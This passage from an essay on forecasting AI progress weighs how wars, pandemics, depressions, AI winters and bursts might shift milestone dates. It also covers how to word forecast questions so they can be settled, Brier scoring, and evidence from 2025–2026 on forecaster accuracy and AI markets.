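| Engineered pandemic | no separate figure | no separate figure | no separate figure | 5% | 1.3% |
| Depression | 10% | 2.6% | 50% | 5% | 1.3% |

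The chance of avoiding all four is 60% over 20 years and about 87% over five. No derailment happened between 2023 and 2026, and the same yearly risks over the remaining 16 years give a 66% chance of reaching 2043 without one.

It is easy to make mistakes when converting yearly risks into risks over longer periods. One row of the paper's forecasts gives a 2% yearly risk of a COVID-like pandemic and a 66.8% chance of one within 20 years. But 66.8% is the chance of avoiding such a pandemic for 20 years (0.98^20 = 0.668), so the chance of having one is about 33%. The error doesn't affect the final estimates, which use the 1% risk of a more severe pandemic.

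### How the length of the delay matters

Suppose a milestone would certainly arrive within five years if nothing went wrong, with every date in that period equally likely. A pandemic on the scale of 1918 would delay it by two years. The pandemic would make the milestone miss the five-year deadline only if it was due in the last two years (a 40% chance) and the pandemic struck before it arrived (about a 4% chance). The chance of both is about 1.6%, roughly a third of the chance that such a pandemic happens at all in those five years.

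A ten-year delay would raise the figure only to 2.5%. About half of the pandemics during the five years would come after the milestone, too late to delay it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get higher figures partly because they expected transformative AGI to arrive in the last few years before 2043, if it arrived by then. A date that late leaves nearly 20 years for something to go wrong and little time to catch up. They advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce their derailment estimates substantially. So the figures in the last column of the table are probably too high for a milestone that could come at any time in the next five years.

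In their estimates for 2100, the chance of avoiding derailment rises to 90% for war, 95% for pandemics and 98% for depression, or 84% for all three. It rises even though more catastrophes will happen by 2100 than by 2043, because the field would have decades to recover from most of them.

### Where the war and depression figures come from

War accounts for most of the derailment risk, and most of that comes from a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected forecasts of such an attack. In July 2021, the median forecast from six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) was a 14% chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance over 15 years is 36%.

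Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give a much higher 15-year figure of 71%, which is hard to defend. In three yearly polls of international relations experts, between 6% and 11% expected China to use force against Taiwan within a year. They treated the average, 8%, as a yearly probability. But the share of experts who answer "yes" is not the probability that China will use force. If every expert thought the risk was 30%, they would all answer "no", and this method would put the risk at zero.

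The superforecasters gave a 14% chance of such a conflict in the five years to July 2026, and none occurred. That outcome was likely if the true risk was 14%, but also if it was 5% or 30%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards about a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 10% chance of a world war. They settled on 40% for a severe war of either kind, because they thought progress in AI would make war more likely. Without that adjustment, the total would be 37% if the two risks were independent, or 30% if every world war began over Taiwan. The adjustment therefore adds between three and ten percentage points.

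The estimate for depressions depends on a single event, the Great Depression. US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the 1930s and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted this as one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years, which gives a 10% chance of another within 20 years. The Jeffreys prior, used earlier for winters, gives 13%. The fall in patents may exaggerate the damage, since engineers still invented a great deal in the 1930s.

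### Objections to multiplying the risks

Multiplying 70%, 90% and 95% gives a 60% chance of avoiding all three kinds of derailment, but this assumes the risks are independent, and a world war could easily bring a depression and spread disease. If pandemics and depressions derailed progress only when war had already done so, the chance would be 70%. If no two derailments coincided, it would be 55%. Dependence among the three risks therefore can't change the answer by more than ten points.

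Double counting between depressions and AI winters may matter more. A depression would probably cut AI investment, and a collapse in AI investment could help cause a depression, so a forecaster who subtracts the full risk of each counts some futures twice.

A more general complaint is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look improbable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to reach 0.4% and admitted that any such framework is "almost fated" to give low odds. They cite as a warning Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which assumed six hurdles with a 50% chance of clearing each. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the estimated chance of clearing the sixth should be above 50%.

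They argue in defence that the steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that the same method gives 41% for 2100. Removing all three derailments raises the total only from 0.4% to 0.67%, so they explain little of why it is low. The other steps need more scrutiny, particularly the 16% chance that AGI becomes cheap enough to run.

Chains can also leave out alternative routes within a single step. After an invasion of Taiwan, developers could still use the chips they had, find better methods or buy from other manufacturers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that a severe war would make developers miss the milestone at 75%. If developers still reached it in time by one of these routes in a third of those cases, that chance would fall to 50%, and the derailment risk from war would fall from 30% to 20%. The 75% estimate is already meant to include these routes, but nobody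 can check whether they were given enough weight.

AI may also change the risks themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect it to speed up vaccine development, which lowers the risk from natural pandemics, and to help people design dangerous pathogens, which raises the risk from engineered ones. They put the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills about 1% of humanity at roughly 3% in 20 years, and the chance that one delays AGI at 5%. The second figure is higher because it is for a world with rapid AI progress. A rival government might also attack a country that seemed close to AGI. If so, war is most likely in the futures where AI is advancing fastest, and estimates based on the historical record will be too low for those futures.

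### Why surveys leave catastrophes out

Large surveys of AI researchers often instruct respondents to ignore pandemics, wars and depressions. AI Impacts, for example, has asked when machines will outperform people, assuming that scientific work continues without major disruption. This assumption is reasonable because researchers know more about AI than about the risk of a war over Taiwan, and the median answer would be hard to interpret if some of them accounted for a war and others didn't.

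Survey answers that assume no derailment overstate the chance of reaching a milestone if readers treat them as forecasts of what will actually happen. If a survey gives a 50% chance within five years and the chance of derailment is 13%, the overall chance is about 44%. Over 20 years, a 40% risk of derailment would cut a 50% chance to 30% if the milestone could only arrive near the end. If it could arrive at any time during the 20 years, the overall chance is nearer 40%.

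Forecasting sites don't usually ask forecasters to assume that no catastrophe will interrupt progress, so their probabilities already include the risk of wars and pandemics. A forecaster who lowers those probabilities to account for such events is counting the same risk twice.

### A halt and a reversal

Progress halts when AI stops improving but people can keep using existing systems, and it reverses when AI becomes worse or scarcer. COVID-19 caused neither, and most of the ways war could delay AI would cause a halt. A lasting reversal would require losing several things that are difficult to lose together.

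The models themselves are probably the safest. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. People around the world have copies of the open models, so a war would have to destroy a great many computers to eliminate them. The strongest models are more exposed because a few companies keep them secret, but these companies can store copies in several places.

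Skilled people are harder to replace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that AI researchers are concentrated around San Francisco and London, and think losing thousands of them could set the field back years. Survivors could still read the published research, but nobody has written down everything an experienced team knows about training a large model or running a chip plant.

Without electricity, data centres stop, but their chips remain usable. If power stations restart within months, progress halts rather than reverses. If they stay out of action for a decade, the chips will age and the companies that owned them may no longer exist.

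Chip plants are the weakest point because they depend on so many suppliers, including specialists that make critical parts in a single factory. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", since its plants need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Even a bloodless invasion could therefore stop production.

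### How much depends on Taiwan

In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that TSMC made all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since then, because TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

TSMC is expanding quickly in the United States. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to an existing US commitment of $165 billion, for a total of 12 chip plants and a research centre in Arizona (Chen (2026), *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*). Deutscher (2026) reported another $100 billion in December, in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. President Trump has claimed that the United States could capture half of the world chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that American capacity would not match TSMC's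 capacity in Taiwan, where the company plans 16 plants and advanced packaging facilities, which join processors to their memory (*TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026)).

A war over Taiwan would not end chip production, because many manufacturers make chips, including the types that ran short in 2021. People often exaggerate TSMC's share, and News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026) corrected Trump's statement that it makes nearly all of them. But AI developers have much less choice of manufacturer, and Chen (2026) describes in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* how TSMC's lead in advanced chips gives it growing power over its customers.

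An invented example shows why Taiwan's exact share of AI chip production matters. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity, adds 100 units a year and retires 20. After a normal year it has 180. If Taiwan makes 90% of the new chips and all of its production stops, the world adds only 10 units and ends the year with 90, a small reversal. If Taiwan makes 60%, the world adds 40 and ends with 120, so capacity still grows, though far more slowly. With these numbers, a war that stops all Taiwanese production causes a reversal only if Taiwan's share is above 80%.

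Even a fall from 100 to 90 would not necessarily make the best systems worse. Methods that were 11% more efficient would make up for it, and even the low-end estimates of algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' work are far higher than that. But a long shortage would also slow the search for better methods.

Replacing the lost production would take years. Samsung, Intel and the plants TSMC runs abroad would have no spare capacity, and a chip designed for one manufacturer's process needs extensive redesign before another can make it. AI companies would also have to outbid the makers of phones and other profitable products for whatever chips were available.

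### Recovery after a collapse

Pandemics reduce the supply of workers but, unlike wars, do not destroy buildings and machines, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues summarise. A chip plant left with half its staff after a pandemic could reopen once it had trained replacements, while a bombed plant would also have to wait for new equipment.

Countries have recovered surprisingly fast from physical destruction. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the typical Japanese city regained its relative size within about 15 years of the Second World War. But Japan could buy machinery from the United States, whose factories had survived. If a war destroyed the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States together, no other country could sell them replacements.

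The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably regain industrial technology even after a much deeper collapse that killed most people. His main worry was that people have already used up much of the easily mined coal that powered the first industrial revolution. His argument concerns recovery over centuries, and there is no comparable case to test it on. For a forecast that ends in 2035 or 2045, a collapse on this scale means that the milestone isn't reached in time.

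A forecaster can therefore treat most reversals as very long halts. The difference between the two matters more for planning. Companies could resume after a halt with the same chips and staff, and methods invented in the meantime might produce a burst of progress, but after a reversal they would first have to recover the progress they had lost.

### Shocks that speed AI up

Disasters can also speed up progress. Heinrich and Yang point out that the Second World War disrupted many researchers' lives but also led to major advances in computers, aircraft and rockets. Fink and colleagues add that American wartime research laid the foundation for many later inventions. COVID-19 pushed work and shopping online so quickly that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "two years' worth of digital transformation in two months". Revenue from the company's cloud service was 59% higher than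 a year earlier (The Next Web's *Microsoft stock pumps after it sees two years of digital transformation* (2020)).

Fast progress in a crisis may slow later work. Heinrich and Yang found that US patent applications grew strongly in fields directly relevant to COVID-19, but not in the fields that supply the underlying knowledge. They interpret this as a shift from basic to applied research. Wars can also reduce research funding. The Vietnam War, for example, led Congress to restrict what research the Pentagon could fund.

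Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply their forecast by the chance of avoiding each derailment. That chance can never exceed 100%, so a war or pandemic can only lower the result, even if it would speed up progress. The alternative is to make a separate forecast for each kind of future and average them.

Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving within five years in ordinary conditions. A 13% risk of derailment lowers this to about 26%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a military emergency leads governments to put far more money and chips into AI, raising the milestone's chance to 60%. That leaves an 82% chance of ordinary conditions, so the overall forecast is 0.05 × 60% + 0.82 × 30%, or about 28%. Including the emergency therefore reverses roughly a third of the reduction caused by the risk of derailment.

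## Combining the parts into one forecast and scoring it

A forecaster can combine a trend with winters, bursts and catastrophes by estimating when a milestone would arrive in each kind of future, giving each future a probability, and averaging the dates weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities and delays are judgements, so it is worth checking how much the forecast depends on each.

### A worked example

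The numbers in this example are illustrative. Extending the trend puts a milestone five years away. A winter would add 6.5 years, a little longer than either of the two AI winters usually counted. A burst would halve the wait, and a catastrophe would add seven years.

| What happens | Probability | Years to the milestone | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 60% | 5 | 3.0 |
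| Winter | 15% | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Burst | 20% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |

The mean is about 5.8 years, only ten months later than the trend alone, because the early and late cases mostly cancel out. The mean alone therefore understates how much winters, bursts and catastrophes matter. The possible dates run from 2.5 to 12 years, and there is a 40% chance that the trend date is wrong by at least two and a half years.

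The weights are lower than the chances of the events themselves. The historical counts suggested about a 25% chance that a winter starts within five years. But a winter that starts in the fourth year, or one that cuts funding while capability keeps rising, would delay the milestone by much less than 6.5 years. The weight for catastrophes is below the 13% derailment risk for a similar reason.

The table also treats each date as exact, which causes trouble when estimating the chance of reaching the milestone within five years. The trend case falls right on the deadline, so the chance is 80% if the last day counts and 20% if it doesn't. If the trend date is as likely to be slightly early as slightly late, half of the trend case's 60% falls before the deadline and the chance is 50%.

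Changing the weights has little effect on the mean and a much larger effect on the extremes.

| Trend / winter / burst / catastrophe | Mean | Chance within 3 years | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 15 / 20 / 5 | 5.8 years | 20% | 20% |
| 50 / 25 / 20 / 5 | 6.5 years | 20% | 30% |
| 40 / 15 / 40 / 5 | 5.3 years | 40% | 20% |
| 35 / 25 / 35 / 5 | 6.1 years | 35% | 30% |

The median is five years in every row. In the last row, the trend is more likely to fail than to hold, but the mean is only about three months later than in the first row.

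The length of the winter matters more than its exact probability. If a winter added 15 years instead of 6.5, the mean would rise to 7.1 years. Raising the winter's probability from 15% to 35% would have about the same effect. Winter length was also the least stable estimate from the historical record.

So far the forecast has treated a winter and a catastrophe as mutually exclusive, although a war or depression could easily cause investors to withdraw. Suppose instead that a catastrophe still has a 5% chance but brings a winter in 60% of cases. The chance of both is then 3%. The total chance of a winter stays at 15%, so 12% of futures have only a winter, 2% have only a catastrophe, 20% have a burst and 63% follow the trend.

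If the delays add up, a future with both takes 18.5 years. Correlation leaves the mean at 5.8 years, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. It lowers the chance of any delay from 20% to 17%, but raises the average for the slowest 5% of futures from 12 years to 15.9. If the delays overlap completely, so that a future with both takes 12 years, the mean drops to 5.6 years. Correlation therefore matters mostly to someone who has to survive the worst case, such as a company deciding how much cash to hold.

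### Wording a question that someone can settle

People who disagree about AI should still be able to agree on whether a forecast came true. *Another AI Winter*, an essay from 2019, gave a 50% chance that it would be unclear about five years later whether AI had declined. It gave a 40% chance that AI clearly would not have declined and a 10% chance that it clearly would have.

The discussion below the essay shows how this happens. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed asking whether Google's DeepMind would lose 20% of its staff within a year. The number was easy to check, but commenters disagreed about what it would mean. One thought that cutting applied staff to concentrate on research would be little evidence of a winter. Another replied that such cuts are exactly what happens in a winter.

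In spring 2023, an AI governance researcher gave a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. This definition is close to the one used here and much better than most, but it doesn't specify which data to use, whether "by 2030" includes 2030, or whether to measure the fall from the previous year or from the peak. The choice of baseline nearly changed the result in 2023, when investment was 44% below its peak but only 21% below the previous year.

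The 5% forecast looks too low. Two winters in the 67 years to 2023 would have implied about a 24% chance over the forecast period. The researcher argued mainly that AI products were useful and would become profitable, and was right. But the near miss in 2023 came largely from a fall in takeovers, which has little to do with whether chatbots work. If 5% was correct and the yearly risk is constant, the chance of a winter from 2027 to 2030 is a little under 3%.

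Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict a composite "AI winter index" for the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters collectively predicted −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Readers would need the index's formula to tell whether −0.5 indicates a slowdown or a boom, and whether an error of 0.132 is large. AI investment reached a record high in 2021.

Composite measures can also hide large changes in their parts, even when the formula is public. Suppose an index averages the growth of investment and the growth of press coverage. If investment rises by 60% and coverage falls by 60%, the index shows no change. It is usually better to ask one question about investment and another about coverage.

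Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt, who hopes to organise resistance to AI companies, gets $25,000 from Marcus, a market trader, if it does, and otherwise pays Marcus $5,000. The bet breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. Remmelt put the chance at about 25%, for an expected profit of $2,500, and Marcus put it at 4%, for an expected profit of $3,800.

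They defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI revenue below $1.6 billion for 2025 or 2026, Anthropic revenue below $400 million for either year, and Nvidia data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion for a quarter. With less than four weeks left, Remmelt will almost certainly lose. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is almost 13 times the threshold.

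The other two thresholds were already far from being met at the end of 2024. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. To trigger the bet, those figures would have had to fall by 71% and 56%, respectively. Instead, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025.

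The wording has a small flaw that did no harm. Nvidia's financial year runs ahead of the calendar, so its "Q4 2026" ended in January 2026, and the two sides could have argued about which quarters counted. A more serious flaw is that the criteria measure only revenue. Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment while subscription revenue held up, so he could have been right about the crash and still lost.

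Some forecasts can't be settled because they leave a key term undefined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The prediction did not define AGI (artificial general intelligence).

A usable question about an AI winter might read: "Will worldwide corporate AI investment in any calendar year from 2027 to 2030 be at or below half of its highest earlier yearly total, in current dollars, according to the first edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index* that covers that year?" It should also name a replacement source in case Stanford HAI stops publishing the series. The question will miss some events that feel like winters, but its answer should be hard to dispute.

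### Autumn 2026 under these definitions

AI shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, at least 10% below its peak, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip makers was down as much as 11.2% during the day (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). The hundred largest Nasdaq companies were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, over three times global AI investment in 2025.

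The market has stayed volatile. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that the chip index passed 10,000 and then fell 6.4% the next day, 4 December.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day.

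| Measure | Autumn 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Sharp falls in November and December | Downturn |
| Cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt | Record high | Downturn |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Up 110% in a year | Boom |
| Yearly worldwide AI investment | No full-year total yet; a winter needs about $291 billion or less | Undecided |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 14 points a year, against 6 before reasoning models | Burst since 2024 |
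| Mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Fits a burst |

By the working definitions, AI is in a burst and almost certainly not in a winter. The share prices don't count towards either. The proof is a single result, so it can't show by itself that the pace has changed, although it is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

The revenue figures are weaker evidence about the future than they look, because Nvidia's quarter ended eleven days before the sell-off and its sales depend on orders customers placed earlier. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, which would be growth of 12%, down from 20% in the last one.

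The debt market may be more informative. Reuters reports that the price of insuring loans to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, hit a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. If that capacity doesn't open in 2028, AI capabilities would improve more slowly and investment would slow too, but not for another year or more.

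### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

The best long-range test so far began in 2022, when 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

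| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat two trivial methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't beat extending the trend, which is a good reason to give the trend the largest weight in a combined forecast.

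Forecasts over a single year have gone better. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
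| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was the worst miss. Epoch AI notes that the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even so, many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. The same people expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

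More recent forecasts have also fallen behind. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel for the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

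In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, with a $1 million prize for each. The proof came in the first year. If the chance was the same each year for about 15 years, the forecast implied only about a 6% chance of that, so it scores worse on timing than on whether the event happened by 2040.

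All these questions resolved during a boom, when the forecasters who expect the most growth score best. Nobody has yet tested the same forecasters on a downturn, and those who predicted 2025 most accurately could easily be the last to predict an AI winter.

AI systems may soon forecast better than people. Several are now statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison is shaky because superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, so the Institute has to extrapolate their performance. It is also weak evidence about how well AI systems forecast ten years ahead.

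### Current timelines

Forecasts of advanced AI are decades apart, partly because they concern different events.

| Source | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
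| Metaculus, June 2026 | First general AI system | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | June 2028 |

The experts' 2050 date is conditional, so it needs adjusting before anyone uses it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if it did, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), in the late 2050s. That is well after Metaculus's range for general AI, which runs from March 2029 to June 2041.

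Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading laboratory would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they compare events with their scenario *AI 2027* and find that progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecaster who wants the actual date has to allow for delays from government restrictions and other interruptions. The Metaculus dates should already include these delays.

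### The Brier score, and why winters take decades to score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain but wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters average their scores over many questions, and a lower average is better.

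If the AI market bet ends without a crash, Remmelt's 25% scores 0.0625 and Marcus's 4% scores 0.0016. If there had been a crash, they would have scored 0.5625 and 0.9216. Squaring the error means that honesty pays. If the true chance is q, the average score of a forecast p is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability they don't believe.

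A correct forecast gets the better score only on average. Suppose two people forecast the chance of an AI winter in every five-year period, one at 25% and the other at 4%, and 25% is correct. The person who says 4% will still get the better score in three periods out of four. Each period without a winter is 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, times as likely under the lower forecast, so it would take ten such periods in a row, or 50 years, for the evidence to favour that forecast by more than ten to one. A single winter would favour the higher forecast by about six to one.

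Scores on different questions are also not comparable. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as of October 2025. Someone who forecasts a 4% chance of an AI winter will score much better than both until a winter arrives, without having shown any skill.

Predictions without probabilities are even harder to judge. The State of AI Report has a public record of 59 graded predictions since 2018, and 53% of them came true. That would be a poor result if Benaich had been 90% sure of each prediction, but an impressive one if each had been unlikely. Lee reports that the latest ten predictions did worse, with two right, five partly right and three wrong.

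A practical approach is to forecast and score things that resolve sooner, such as next year's investment, Nvidia's next four quarters or the capability index every six months. This gives dozens of results within a few years, but they are correlated, because one burst or one bust would move most of them together. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to what people believed about long-range risks, so a good record on next year's benchmarks is weak evidence that someone is right about the 2030s.

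### When to revise the forecast

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the weights, because bad news is easy to explain away after it arrives. The size of a revision depends on how much more often a sign appears before a winter than at other times. If the winter has a weight of 15%, a sign that is three times as likely before a winter as at other times raises that weight to 35%. If the other three weights shrink in proportion, the mean wait in the worked example rises from 5.8 to 7.1 years, and the chance of waiting more than ten years rises from 20% to 38%.

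A fall in share prices deserves less than that. *Another AI Winter* mentions a bubble in Nvidia's shares that ended in 2018, followed by a slight fall in its revenue, and no winter came. The following signs would be stronger:

- Stanford HAI reports a year of investment at least 30% below the peak, which now means about $407 billion or less. Investment had fallen that far in 2022, the year before the near miss.
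- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls for two quarters in a row. These figures come out every three months, long before the yearly totals.
- Data-centre builders cancel projects that they have already started, or can't refinance their debts.
- Businesses that have used AI for several years stop renewing their contracts. This would suggest that the technology has disappointed, and so a longer winter.
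- The Epoch Capabilities Index moves 7 points away from its trend line in either direction.
- The pace of progress at a leading laboratory doubles again without a matching rise in compute. This should increase the weight on a burst.
- Fighting or a blockade stops chip production in Taiwan, or a pandemic closes the most advanced plants. The catastrophe has then happened, and only the length of the delay is left to estimate.

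Forecasters tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Some of this is a proper response to shared news. But a forecaster who already expects to move to an earlier date next quarter has evidence that the current forecast leaves out, and should change it now.
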